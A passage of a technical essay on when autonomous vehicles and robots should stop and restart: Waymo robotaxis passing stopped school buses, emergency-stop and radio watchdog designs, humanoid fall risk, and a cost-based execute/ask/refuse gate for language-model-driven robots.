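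In response to the query, Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging if true, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires a camera or a witness. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that the recorded cases are probably a small part of the total because many districts have no cameras on their buses.

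### A question sent to Michigan

The NTSB, which had investigated the Tempe crash, published detailed preliminary findings on one of the later violations in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 in the morning on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The first vehicle to stop for it was an empty Waymo coming the other way. Three cars travelling in the same direction as the bus then passed it in the next lane.

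Once stopped, the Waymo sent a question to a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, who gives driverless cars information or advice: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before the worker answered, another car passed the bus in the lane next to the Waymo. The worker answered "No". The Waymo drove on past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed.

David Shepardson of Reuters (2026) reports in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars prompted the question. The NTSB gives only the order of events, and the robotaxi might have asked anyway. If the passing cars did influence it, they were poor evidence that the bus's signals were off, because cameras on Austin's school buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year.

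The NTSB hasn't said what the worker saw, whether it was live video or a still image, or how long the answer took. A flashing light is dark for part of each cycle, so a still image can make an active signal look switched off, though it would not hide an extended arm. It also isn't public whether the car's software had recognised the lights and the arms, or how much weight it gave the worker's answer.

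It is unclear whether a confidence threshold played a part. The car might have sent its question because its score for "active signals" fell between two thresholds, or because it was programmed to send one about every stopped bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how its cars detect and classify stopped buses, and what criteria a car or a remote worker uses to decide that the car may proceed. Waymo's answers do not appear to be public.

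### What may release a stop

After the November fix, a car was no longer supposed to drive on to avoid blocking priority vehicles. In January a car drove on anyway, apparently because a person gave it a wrong answer. Fixing these causes one at a time leaves the ones nobody has thought of yet. A safer rule lists the few conditions that may release a stop and ignores everything else. For a school bus, the car could stay stopped until the lights are off and the arms are folded, or until the bus has driven away. It would not drive on because of other drivers' behaviour or its own predictions about traffic.

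The evidence for release should also have to last. Suppose that a waiting car checks the bus once a second and has a 1% chance each time of wrongly concluding that the signals are off. During a 30-second stop, the chance of at least one such mistake is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26,

or 26%. If the car may move only after three such readings in a row, and the errors are independent, the chance falls to about 0.003%. The price is a few seconds' delay after the bus has finished. A persistence filter is therefore much safer on the decision to restart than on the decision to stop. It still fails when errors last, for instance when a lorry hides the stop arm for ten seconds, so "arm not visible" should not count as "arm folded".

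A remote worker's answer needs the same scrutiny. Suppose that workers give the wrong answer equally often whether or not the signals are active. The table shows the probability that the signals are still active after a worker answers "No":

| Car's estimate before asking | Worker wrong 10% of the time | Worker wrong 2% of the time | Worker wrong 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |
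| 95% | 68% | 28% | 2% |
| 99% | 92% | 67% | 9% |

If driving past an active bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, then under the decision rule from the first section the car should stay stopped whenever the probability of active signals is above about 1%. It could then go in only one of the nine cases in the table. A second worker would help. If the prior estimate is 95% and two independent workers are each wrong 2% of the time, two answers of "No" lower the probability to 0.8%. But two people looking at the same unclear picture are likely to make the same mistake.

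The wording of the question also matters, because "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, and a "No" to either one produces the same answer. A worker who can't make out the stop arm may also answer "No", which can give the car permission to drive. It would be safer to ask the worker to confirm that the lights are off and the arms are folded, and to keep the car stopped unless the worker gives a clear "yes". MammoBot's requirements for restarting follow the same principle.

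A strict rule can leave a car stranded behind a bus whose stop arm has jammed, or in the path of an ambulance. The car needs a way out, but it doesn't have to pass the bus. It could reverse or turn around if there is room, or wait for someone at the scene to take charge. A remote worker could help plan the manoeuvre without the power to declare the stop over.

### Waymo's defence and its critics

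When Waymo announced the recall, it said its November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, added that Waymo's cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did. In the recall report, Waymo said that the fault had caused no collisions and that the cars' systems for detecting and avoiding people had kept working as the cars passed the buses.

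None of the two dozen passes ended in a collision, but by the formula used earlier for spoken stops, that rules out only collision rates above about 12% a pass. The true rate is probably far lower, since the cars do brake for people they detect. But a stop arm also protects children whom a car can't yet detect because they are behind the bus. In a Santa Monica crash on 23 January 2026, apparently with no school bus involved, a nine-year-old girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and a Waymo braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Braking made the impact much slower, but a car already stopped for a school bus doesn't have to detect a child and brake in time.

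The comparison with human drivers is harder to judge. On 12 January, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers. When NewsNation reported 19 Waymo violations, Austin ISD had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August, so Waymo's share was about 0.3%. If its cars made up 0.3% of the vehicles that met stopped buses in Austin, they did about as well as other vehicles. Koopman's rough estimate in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* is that they were perhaps ten times worse. On these figures, that would mean they made up only about one in 3,500 of the vehicles that met stopped buses. NHTSA asked Waymo how often its cars had met a stopped bus, and that number would make the comparison much easier to judge.

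Koopman also says that a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence. That comparison is a little unfair, because Waymo's fleet covers far more miles than any one person. His argument about testing is stronger. He writes that if the behaviour was new in autumn 2025, the safety record from earlier miles came from different software. Waymo's recall report confirms that the behaviour first appeared with the August release. The fleet had passed 100 million miles in July, so it had driven all of those miles on earlier software.

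A commenter on Koopman's post objected that cars that are much safer overall could still save lives even if they do worse in a few rare situations. That may be true, but Waymo had options between running its service as before and shutting it down. The hours the district asked for would have significantly disrupted the service, taking cars off the road for about a third of each school day, including the busiest times. Koopman suggests less disruptive measures, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses.

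The general safety figures did not persuade district officials. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, said the videos showed that children were less safe when a Waymo passed a bus illegally. In January the district again asked Waymo to stop operating while students were using the buses, and said it was still considering legal action.

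### Stops ordered by people

A stop command from a police officer or crossing guard also lasts until that person withdraws it. The command may be a raised hand, a hand-held sign or a patrol car parked across the road.

A patrol car blocking a lane is also an obstacle, and driving software is designed to find a way around obstacles. To obey the officer, the software has to recognise that the car is there to stop traffic, even if there is room to drive past. Koopman raises a similar problem with stop signs, which mean something different in a crossing guard's hand than on a post. Software that recognises the sign perfectly could still apply the wrong rule and move off after a brief halt.

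With hand signals, a car also has to tell a command to stop from one that lets it go again. An officer may hold up a palm to one line of cars while waving another through, so the car has to work out whom each gesture is for. Obeying a wave meant for other cars could send it into crossing traffic, while obeying a palm meant for others usually means only a short wait. The car should therefore need much stronger evidence for "go" than for "stop".

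As with a home robot, anyone should be able to stop the car, but only some people should be able to release it. If an officer has stopped it, a wave from an impatient driver shouldn't set it moving again. The car can't rely on the same officer to release it, because the officer may hand over to a colleague or walk away without signalling. It could accept a release from anyone who is clearly directing traffic, and otherwise stay still while a remote worker contacts the police at the scene.

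## Emergency-stop circuits and radio links that treat silence as a stop

A driverless car that has stopped for a school bus should need clear evidence before it moves again. A conventional emergency stop applies the same rule the whole time a machine is running, by giving the motors power only while current flows through the stop button.

Pressing an emergency-stop button opens its normally closed contacts, which breaks the circuit and stops the machine. A cut wire, a loose plug or a failed power supply has the same effect. Because the stop command is the absence of a signal, most faults cause a false stop, which somebody will notice and repair. By contrast, a robot that relies on a spoken "stop" carries on if its microphone fails, because it receives no command.

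### Faults that hide a pressed button

Some faults keep the current flowing after someone presses the button. The contacts might weld together, or a forklift might crush a cable so that its wires touch and the current bypasses the contacts. The documentation of PLCnext, an industrial control platform, calls for buttons with positive opening, in which pressing the button forces the contacts apart directly. It also describes buttons with two normally closed contacts, so that one can still break its circuit if the other fails.

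An input module reads the two channels and compares them. By default, the module described in Siemens' manual *Digital input module F-DI 8x24VDC HF* (2022) immediately passes on a zero, which means "stop", when one contact has opened and the other seems closed. An engineer can instead set it to pass on the last valid value until the two channels agree or a set time runs out. That time can be as long as 30 seconds, so a badly chosen setting could keep a machine running for that long after one contact had opened.

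The module also tests for short circuits by switching off the supply to a contact for 4.2 milliseconds and checking that the input drops to zero. If it doesn't, current must be arriving by another route, so the module reports a fault and shuts off the input. Rockwell Automation's *Safety Input Modules in CIP Safety Systems* describes test pulses that last less than 0.7 milliseconds and repeat about twice a second, so the module can find a short circuit long before anyone needs the button.

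The Siemens module still filters out changes shorter than a set delay, 3.2 milliseconds by default and 20 at most, so that electrical interference doesn't stop the machine. During a short-circuit test and the recovery after it, which together take 8.4 milliseconds, it passes on the last valid reading. With the default settings, the filter and the test can delay a stop by about 12 milliseconds. A robot arm moving at 25 centimetres a second travels 3 millimetres in that time.

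A filter this short is enough because 24 volts is easy to tell from zero. In the bell-curve model from the first section, the two curves would hardly overlap. A pressed button also latches, so its signal, unlike a shouted word, can't end before the filter has finished.

### What an emergency stop has to do

ISO 13850 sets out the requirements for emergency stops. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop. The stop function must be available at all times and override all the machine's other functions, without interfering with other protection, such as a way to free a trapped person. The machine must stay stopped until somebody deliberately resets the device, and the reset must not restart the machine.

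Three further requirements are harder for some robots to meet. An emergency stop must not be used in place of guards, scanners and other safeguards, it must stop the machine without creating new hazards, and nobody should have to think about the consequences before pressing the button.

A spoken "stop" can supplement an emergency-stop button but not replace it, because loud noise can prevent speech recognition from working even when no part has failed.

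Buttons can produce missed stops too. In a hall with several robots, someone who presses the nearest button may stop the wrong one if it isn't clear which robots the button controls. According to a catalogue summary of the standard, ISO requires that people at a button can identify which machines it controls.

A separate standard, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop. Universal Robots' *Glossary* describes what they mean for a robot arm:

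| Stop category | Movement | Motor power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path | Off at once |
| 1 | The arm stops under control, along its path | Off once the arm is still |
| 2 | The arm stops under control | Stays on |

Category 0 depends least on the control software, which may be the part that has failed. Category 1 is gentler but relies on the controller for a little longer. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Physical AI* that an emergency stop generally has to be category 0 or 1. The standard makes an exception where keeping the power on prevents further hazards, provided that the standstill is monitored. Gao and colleagues also warn that cutting power may release a load or make a robot unstable.

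### Two detectors

The two contacts in a stop button are an example of redundancy, and a designer can combine speech or gesture detectors in the same way. Suppose that two independent detectors each miss 5% of stop commands, and each report a command in 1% of the intervals that contain none. If either detector can stop the robot, a command goes unanswered only when both miss it:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

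The robot makes a false stop unless both detectors are right that there is no command:

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199, or about 2%.

If both detectors must agree before the robot stops, the arithmetic is reversed. Misses rise to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, and false stops fall to 0.01², or 0.01%. A third detector allows a majority vote:

| Rule for stopping | Missed stops | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 5% | 1% |
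| Either of two | 0.25% | 1.99% |
| Both of two | 9.75% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 0.73% | 0.03% |

Adding an independent second detector prevents many more missed stops than lowering the threshold on the first. In the bell-curve model, a single detector with its threshold lowered to match the pair's 2% false-stop rate would still miss about 2.8% of commands, eleven times as many as the pair.

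When a false stop does little harm, either detector alone should be able to stop the robot. Requiring both detectors to agree suits a restart, but openWakeWord's optional Silero check also requires agreement before accepting "stop".

These figures hold only if the detectors fail independently. Engineers allow for shared causes with a common-cause factor, the share of failures they expect to hit both channels together. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a factor of 10% for redundant safety hardware and calls it conservative. With that factor, both detectors would miss 0.5% of commands through a shared cause and about another 0.2% by coincidence. The total of 0.7% is nearly three times the figure for independent detectors. If both detectors must agree before the robot stops, the same factor raises false stops from 0.01%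 to about 0.11%.

Speech detectors probably share far more of their failures than electrical contacts do. Two microphones on the same arm pick up the same vacuum cleaner noise, and two recognisers that receive audio through one speech detector both miss any command it discards. If half of all misses have a shared cause, the pair misses 2.6% of commands, about half as many as one detector alone.

One remedy is to make the channels different. *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System* (Wen and Tan, 2026) describes a prototype built with Volvo Group for driverless vehicles in places such as ports and mines. Two processors of different types each read the stop button and check each other's results, and each has its own watchdog. Wen and Tan estimate that the design scores 80 on a checklist of precautions against shared failures, where the pass mark is 65. But both processors are on one chip,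 and the score doesn't measure how often the channels fail together. Gao and colleagues warn that shared power, memory or scheduling can disable a robot's control software and its safeguards at the same time.

A button and a voice detector share fewer causes of failure than two voice detectors do. Noise doesn't affect the button, and someone whose hands are trapped can still shout. But both depend on a person giving the command, and someone frozen with fear may neither press the button nor shout. A scanner or force sensor that triggers a protective stop covers that case.

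Someone also has to check that both channels still work. If one detector fails unnoticed, the robot goes back to missing 5% of commands, while its owner still believes it misses 0.25%.

### Radio silence

A radio link has no contacts to open, so designers use repeated messages in place of a closed circuit. The transmitter sends an "all is well" message several times a second, and a watchdog on the robot stops it when the messages cease. A flat battery, a broken antenna or too great a distance therefore stops the robot, as a cut wire would in a wired circuit.

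Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Athena*, describe a low-cost version for a 50-kilogram tracked rescue robot. A handheld sender with a stop button transmits its state 20 times a second over two short-range radio links and about nine times a second over a slower long-range one. It also transmits immediately when someone presses the button. If nothing arrives on any link for 300 milliseconds, the robot cuts power to its motors.

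They switched the stop on and off 1,000 times in each of five settings:

| Setting | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view, 12 m | 8 ms | 29 ms |
| Pillar in the way, 3 m | 8 ms | 113 ms |
| Closed glass door, 12 m | 8 ms | 62 ms |
| Building wall, 12 m | 33 ms | 128 ms |
| Long-range link only, clear view, 12 m | 249 ms | 268 ms |

These are the times between releasing the stop and the return of power. Fabian and colleagues timed the release because the voltage takes time to drain after the power is cut, which would make the measurement less precise. A stop message travels the same way, so the figures are a fair guide to the radio delay after someone presses the button. Fabian and colleagues didn't test the 300-millisecond cut-off with these measurements, and they don't report how often lost messages stopped the robot needlessly. At its top speed of 1.5 metres a second,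 Athena would travel 45 centimetres before the cut-off took effect, plus the distance it needs to come to rest.

The cut-off time is a persistence filter. Suppose a robot relies on one link that carries 20 messages a second and loses one in ten at random. If the robot stops after two lost messages in a row (100 milliseconds), it makes about 650 false stops an hour. If it waits for six (300 milliseconds), it makes one about every 15 hours. A real link would do worse because losses come in bursts, such as when the robot drives behind a wall. Athena reduces the problem by cutting power only when all three links are silent.

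A filter on a watchdog is much safer than a filter on a spoken command. Interference can cause a false stop or delay a real one, but as long as the watchdog works, the delay can't exceed 300 milliseconds. A persistence filter on speech has no such limit, because noise in the room can mask every "stop" that someone shouts.

This guarantee fails if old messages count as new ones. According to Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* documentation, the four-legged robot Spot guards against this by sending a number with each reply. The next check-in must return that number with every binary digit flipped, so a program that has frozen or keeps repeating an old answer doesn't reset the timer.

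Spot's owner chooses the time limit. The main sender's limit can be as long as 65,530 seconds, or about 18 hours, which would be far too long to protect anyone near the robot. Since version 3.3 of the software, owners can also run Spot without this service. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* offers a series of responses to lost contact. In its example, Spot logs the loss after 10 seconds, starts walking back after 15, shuts off its motors after 25 and turns itself off after 60. These delays are sensible for a robot that has walked out of range during an inspection, but far too long for one that is pinning somebody against a wall.

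### Permission that a person keeps renewing

A regular message proves only that the sender works. If Athena's operator put the handset down and walked away, the handset would keep sending its all-clear signal. A hold-to-run control also requires the person's continued action. The machine moves only while someone presses a switch, and letting go of the switch is the stop command.

In a spoken version, the robot would have to move only while it kept hearing a word such as "go". Suppose the user says "go" every second and the detector recognises it 95% of the time. If one miss stops the robot, it halts every 20 seconds on average. If it takes three misses in a row, and the misses are independent, the robot halts about once every 2.3 hours, but it then needs about three seconds to respond when the user falls silent. In steady noise the misses wouldn't be independent, and noise that sounds like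 "go" would delay the stop further. Few people would want to talk continuously for an entire meal while an arm fed them.

Short steps are more practical. An assistive arm could move five centimetres for each "closer" and then wait. If the user says nothing, or noise hides the word, the arm stays where it is. This makes long movements tedious, so it suits the last few centimetres before the arm touches someone.

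Gestures are easier to sustain than words. A robot could move only while its camera sees a raised open hand, and a lowered hand, a blocked view or a failed light would all stop it. The camera must not mistake a coat on a hook for a hand, though, because the robot would then keep moving. Many users of assistive arms cannot raise a hand, but a switch beside the head or under a finger can do the same job without recognition software. Some people grip harder when frightened or during a spasm, so a three-position switch, which stops the machine when the user either lets go or squeezes hard, is safer than one that stops it only on release.

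Designers can adapt test pulses to speech even if they can't adapt hold-to-run. In a design like VoiceGuard's, an unplugged microphone looks the same as a quiet user unless something else monitors the microphone. The robot could play a recorded "stop" softly through a small loudspeaker every few seconds and check that the detector responds. If the detector missed several tests in a row, because of a fault or the noise of a vacuum cleaner, the robot would slow down or stop until the detector responded again.

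The arm would have to ignore its own test word without ignoring a person who spoke at the same moment. A loudspeaker beside the microphone would also be easier to hear than a weak voice two metres away, so the test word would have to be quiet enough that the arm would miss it before it missed the voice. No test of this kind is reported for any of the voice-controlled arms described earlier, but it would make one of the worst causes of missed stops cause false stops instead.

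### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Treating silence as a stop is safe only if the robot can stop safely. A factory arm with brakes stays put when its motors lose power, but a walking humanoid falls over.

Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the fail-passive gap. A fail-passive machine is safe without power, so no part of it has to keep working once it has stopped. A humanoid's safe state is a balanced standstill, which requires working motors, sensors and balancing software. If any of these fails, the robot may fall, and cutting the power mid-stride makes a fall certain.

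A report from August 2026 describes a work cell for a Unitree G1, a small humanoid robot that picked up a one-inch cube, carried it and put it down in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain, which detects anyone who crosses its beams, guarded the open side. The curtain and an emergency-stop button were connected to a safety controller, which sent the stop command to the robot by radio. A comparable Siemens system for ordinary machines uses two contactors, heavy-duty switches, to cut the power, and engineers know how often those fail. In the humanoid cell, the robot's own software takes the place of the contactors, and nobody has established a failure rate for it.

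The certified parts also react much faster than the robot can stop. Detecting a person, filtering the input, running the safety program and sending the command take at most 100 milliseconds when the radio works normally. The robot then needs up to 20 milliseconds to receive the command and between 0.3 and 1 second to stop. Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, but this assumes the normal radio delay of up to 39 milliseconds. Their watchdog allows a delay of 192 milliseconds, which raises the total to almost 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers two metres in that time, more than the shorter side of the cell, and the robot may also be walking towards them.

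The watchdog was tested by breaking communication in four ways: switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting an antenna, disconnecting the wired link and stopping the safety controller. In three trials of each, the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and never fell.

Twelve stops without a fall show that the watchdog design can work, but by the formula used earlier for spoken stops, they rule out only fall rates above about 22%. All four methods interrupted the command to the robot, but none disabled the robot's computer, which both receives the stop message and runs the balancing software. That computer is not safety-rated, and if it froze, the robot could lose the ability both to receive a stop command and to carry it out.

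Ding and colleagues left several measurements to a later study: how often the system stops for no reason, how reliably it stays available, how many lost messages the watchdog tolerates, and how stopping distance changes with speed. The rate of false stops matters a great deal for a humanoid because each one could make it fall.

A faster stop isn't always safer. Ding and colleagues point out that a very abrupt halt can make a walking robot lose its balance. If the robot has one foot in the air when the command arrives, it generally has to finish the step before it can stand still, so its stopping time depends on when in the stride someone presses the button.

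### "Would the robot survive the stop?"

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied that question on the same model of humanoid in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*. In simulation, they interrupted a carrying task at many moments and let a fixed stopping routine bring the robot to an upright stance with its arms in a default position. They counted a stop as unsafe if the robot fell or hit anything.

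Stopping was unsafe at nearly 30% of the moments sampled. It was mostly safe while the robot was walking and most dangerous while it was picking up or putting down the object. In most failures, the feet stayed still but the arms or upper body hit something while moving to the default position. The stopping routine had no information about the surroundings, so much of the 30% may come from this particular routine. One that held the arms still near obstacles might do much better.

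Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether a stop would succeed from the robot's current state. It faces the same trade-off as a stop detector:

| Setting | Unsafe moments it recognised | Safe moments it wrongly called unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Most cautious | 99.4% | 38% |
| Middle | 94.1% | 6% |
| Least cautious | 81.5% | 1% |

In five runs on the physical robot that were not part of its training, the network recognised 94% of unsafe moments and wrongly flagged 30% of safe ones. Sun and colleagues argue that more than 99% accuracy on unsafe moments is enough for a demanding industrial reliability level. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote Sun's paper, are more cautious and write that such a monitor doesn't by itself provide the evidence needed for certification.

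The monitor can stop the robot early, before it enters a state from which it can't stop safely. It can also make the robot less likely to stop at a bad moment, which is a much riskier use. If a person has pressed the button, this filters an emergency stop, much as Uber's car waited a second before braking. When a robot is crushing someone's hand against a conveyor, its usual stopping routine might cause a collision, but it still must not carry on. The monitor should determine only how the robot stops, such as by freezing its arms or backing them away, and never whether it stops.

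Four-legged robots have an easier choice because they can lie down. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns that Spot drops if its motors lose power abruptly, and encourages developers to use a command that makes it stop and sit before the power goes off. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* says that the emergency button on the RBQ, another four-legged robot, puts the joints into high damping, so the legs resist movement and the robot may sink to the floor. This doesn't require balance, but the manual tells users to allow about a metre of stopping distance on flat ground and warns that the robot can slide or roll on a slope after the power is off.

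The RBQ also has an "Emergency" button in its app, which cuts power to all the motors. Someone in a hurry therefore has two emergency controls with different effects, although ISO's principle is that nobody should need to consider the effects before pressing one. A person stopping a humanoid that might fall on a bystander also has to consider the effects first.

Gao and colleagues describe a graded set of responses, from which the robot uses the gentlest one that doesn't depend on a failed part. A humanoid could stand still while its balancing software works, lower itself to a crouch if the software reports a fault, and switch to high damping if the main computer stops responding. A separate small controller would have to make that last switch. Where a fall could still hurt someone, an overhead tether or a fence around the area where the robot could land protects people without relying on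 software.

### How a risky stop leads to missed stops

The danger of falling changes the threshold for every stop command. In the first section, a false stop cost 10 and a missed stop 1,000, so the robot should stop when the probability of a real command exceeded about 1%. Now let every stop, true or false, also carry an expected cost *F* from falling. Stopping costs *F* + (1 − *p*) × C_false, and carrying on still costs *p* × C_missed. The robot should therefore stop when

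*p* > (C_false + *F*) / (C_false + C_missed).

Suppose that a fall is as bad as a missed stop and costs 1,000. The last column of the table applies the new threshold to the detector from the first section, in a quiet room where one window in 10,000 contains a command:

| Chance that a stop causes a fall | *F* | Probability needed to stop | Commands missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1% | 51% |
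| 1% | 10 | 2% | 61% |
| 5% | 50 | 6% | 74% |
| 22% | 220 | 23% | 88% |

The last row uses the highest fall rate consistent with the twelve G1 trials. An engineer who knows only those trials could justify any threshold between those in the first and last rows. Raising the threshold would also hide the problem, because the robot would fall less often simply by stopping less often, and it would miss more commands from people who needed it to stop.

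Operators also adjust their own threshold for pressing the stop button. Rainbow Robotics tells RBQ users to press it immediately if there is danger, but warns that repeated unnecessary use can add risk because the robot loses its controlled stability. The warning is accurate, but it also gives operators a reason to hesitate.

Reducing *F* is better than accepting the higher threshold, and a milder response to a doubtful "stop" can reduce it. The robot can hold its arms still where that is safe, finish its step and stand with both feet on the floor, the position in which Ding and colleagues expect it to be most stable. If that causes a fall once in 1,000 stops, *F* is 1 and the threshold stays close to 1%. Riskier responses, such as crouching or cutting the power, can wait until the evidence is stronger or a person presses the button.

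## Setting the threshold by the cost of a missed stop

A humanoid that can hold still, finish its step or cut its power has more than two options, so a single threshold isn't enough to choose between them. The cost rule from the first section works for any number of options if the robot calculates the expected cost of each and chooses the one with the lowest. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies this idea to robots run by language models. It describes a software gate, also called CATWAY, that decides whether a robot should execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it.

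### Execute, ask or refuse

CATWAY considers four conditions an instruction might be in. A clear instruction is one the robot can carry out as stated. An ambiguous one has several readings that lead to different actions, and an infeasible one needs an object or ability the robot lacks. An unsafe one would break a safety rule or comes from someone without the authority to give it. Derner assigns a cost to each combination of action and condition:

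| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an instruction is 90% likely to be clear and 10% likely to be unsafe. The expected cost is 0.1 × 20 = 2 for executing it, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 for asking, and 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for refusing, so the robot asks. When these are the only two possibilities, it executes only if the instruction is more than 95% likely to be clear, and refuses only if it is more than 60% likely to be unsafe. An operator who wants to raise the cost of an unsafe action to 50 can change that one number without retraining anything, and the 95% threshold becomes 98%.

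The four probabilities come from eleven answers by the language model. The first ten, each generated with some randomness, are to the same multiple-choice question about the instruction's condition. In the eleventh, the model rates the instruction's ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, converts the ten answers and three ratings into the probabilities. Derner fitted the regression to 432 labelled household instructions and left it unchanged for every test.

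He tested three small models, each with and without a short reasoning step, on other household instructions, on two new settings (a factory arm and a delivery robot), and on TRUST-NAV, a set of smart-home navigation instructions written by other researchers. The table gives the average cost per instruction:

| Method | Household | New settings | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
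| Prompt that states the costs | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Model plans with no gate | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Prompt that asks for a decision | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

CATWAY had a significantly lower cost in all 18 household comparisons, but in only 9 of 18 comparisons in the new settings and 10 of 18 on TRUST-NAV. It also had an advantage over the other methods in the table because it used labelled examples and eleven model answers for each decision instead of one.

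CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any of the models. By the formula used earlier for spoken stops, the true rate could still be as high as 2.1% for each version of a model. With the plain prompt, the six versions together executed only one unsafe instruction, so CATWAY's lower cost came almost entirely from avoiding other mistakes. CATWAY also executed fewer of the clear household instructions, 72% compared with 92% for the plain prompt.

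### When all ten votes agree

A simpler gate would use the ten votes without the ratings. Its weakness is that the votes are usually unanimous. On the household instructions used for fitting, all ten agreed in 74% to 98% of cases, depending on the model. The designer then has to decide how far to trust a unanimous vote.

It does this by adding a small number, ν, to the count for each condition, as though each had received a fraction of an extra vote. After ten votes for "clear", the counts are 10 + ν for clear and ν for each of the others. Multiplying these by the costs in the table gives 28ν for executing and 10 + 4ν for asking. The gate therefore executes only if

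28ν < 10 + 4ν, or ν < 0.417.

For Gemma 4 without reasoning, the household data gave a ν of 0.447. At that value, a unanimous "clear" vote meant an 88.6% chance that the instruction was clear, just short of the 89.3% needed. So the gate triggered a question about every instruction with a unanimous "clear" vote and never executed a clear instruction in any test. The same happened with Claude Haiku 5.5 without reasoning.

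The household test gave some reason for this caution, since 38 of Gemma's 199 unanimous "clear" votes there were wrong. In the new settings all 42 were right, and the gate triggered 42 needless questions. Its average cost there was 0.271. The cost would have been 0.039 if ν had been set at 0.398, the next lower value Derner tried. CATWAY avoids this jump in cost because the ratings can differ between instructions even when the votes are the same.

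### Continue, slow down or stop

CATWAY was not built for stop commands and would handle them badly. Generating eleven model answers could take too long, and when unsure, it asks a question instead of slowing or stopping the robot. Derner also tested only decisions about text, with no moving robot. But the cost calculation takes almost no time, and a designer can use it with a dedicated stop detector.

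Slowing down can take the place of the question. It costs little if nobody gave a command, and it gives the robot time to gather more evidence. The costs below are illustrative and not Derner's:

| Action | Someone gave a stop command | Nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1,000 | 0 |
| Slow down | 100 | 1 |
| Stop | 0 | 10 |

If *p* is the probability of a real command, continuing costs 1,000*p*, slowing costs 100*p* + (1 − *p*), and stopping costs 10(1 − *p*). Slowing is cheaper than continuing when

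*p* > 1/901, or about 0.11%.

Stopping is cheaper than slowing when

*p* > 9/109, or about 8.3%.

With only two actions, the same costs for continuing and stopping gave a single threshold of about 1%. The third action makes the robot react to much weaker evidence, but it needs stronger evidence before it stops completely. Applied to the detector from the first section, in a quiet room where one window in 10,000 contains a command, the two designs compare as follows:

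| | Stop only | Slow or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Real commands that stop the robot | 49% | 22% |
| Real commands that only slow it | n/a | 54% |
| Real commands with no effect | 51% | 24% |
| False stops per hour | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| False slowdowns per hour | n/a | 38 |
| Average penalty per hour | 228 | 148 |

Slowing cuts the total penalty by about a third and halves the share of commands that have no effect. But the robot also slows needlessly about every 90 seconds, and a penalty of 1 may be too low for the annoyance this causes.

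The figure of 100 for slowing after a real command is right if the slow movement does 50 units of harm before the robot decides again, and the robot then has a 5% chance of missing a repeated command and doing the full 1,000 units (50 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 100). In steady noise, a second miss is more likely. If the chance is 25%, the expected harm from slowing rises to 300.

The next table shows how the thresholds respond, first when slowing protects the person less, and then when stopping carries its own danger, such as a humanoid's fall:

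| Change to the example | Slow above | Stop above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11% | 8.3% |
| Slowing after a real command costs 300 | 0.14% | 2.9% |
| Slowing after a real command costs 500 | 0.20% | 1.8% |
| Slowing after a real command costs 900 | Never | 1.0% |
| Every stop adds an expected cost of 10 | 0.11% | 17% |
| Every stop adds an expected cost of 50 | 0.11% | 54% |
| Every stop adds an expected cost of 100 | 0.11% | Never |

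A false slowdown costs a tenth as much as a false stop, so slowing is worthwhile only if it prevents more than a tenth of the harm from a missed stop. If an arm is already pressing on someone, slowing may not prevent that much, so the robot should skip the slowdown and stop.

The last row shows a risk in using this method. If stopping and slowing after a real command both have a cost of 100, the robot never has a reason to stop, even when it is certain that someone told it to. A designer who gets this result should make stopping safer or check whether slowing prevents 90% of the harm. An emergency-stop button should bypass the calculation.

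Repeated votes would be too coarse for thresholds this low. If a model answers "no stop command" ten times out of ten and the designer adds half a vote to each side, the probability of a command is 0.5/11, or 4.5%, so the robot would move slowly all day. It would reach full speed only if ν, the fraction of a vote added to each side, were below about 0.011, which means treating ten matching answers as near-certain proof.

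### Confidence in unfamiliar conditions

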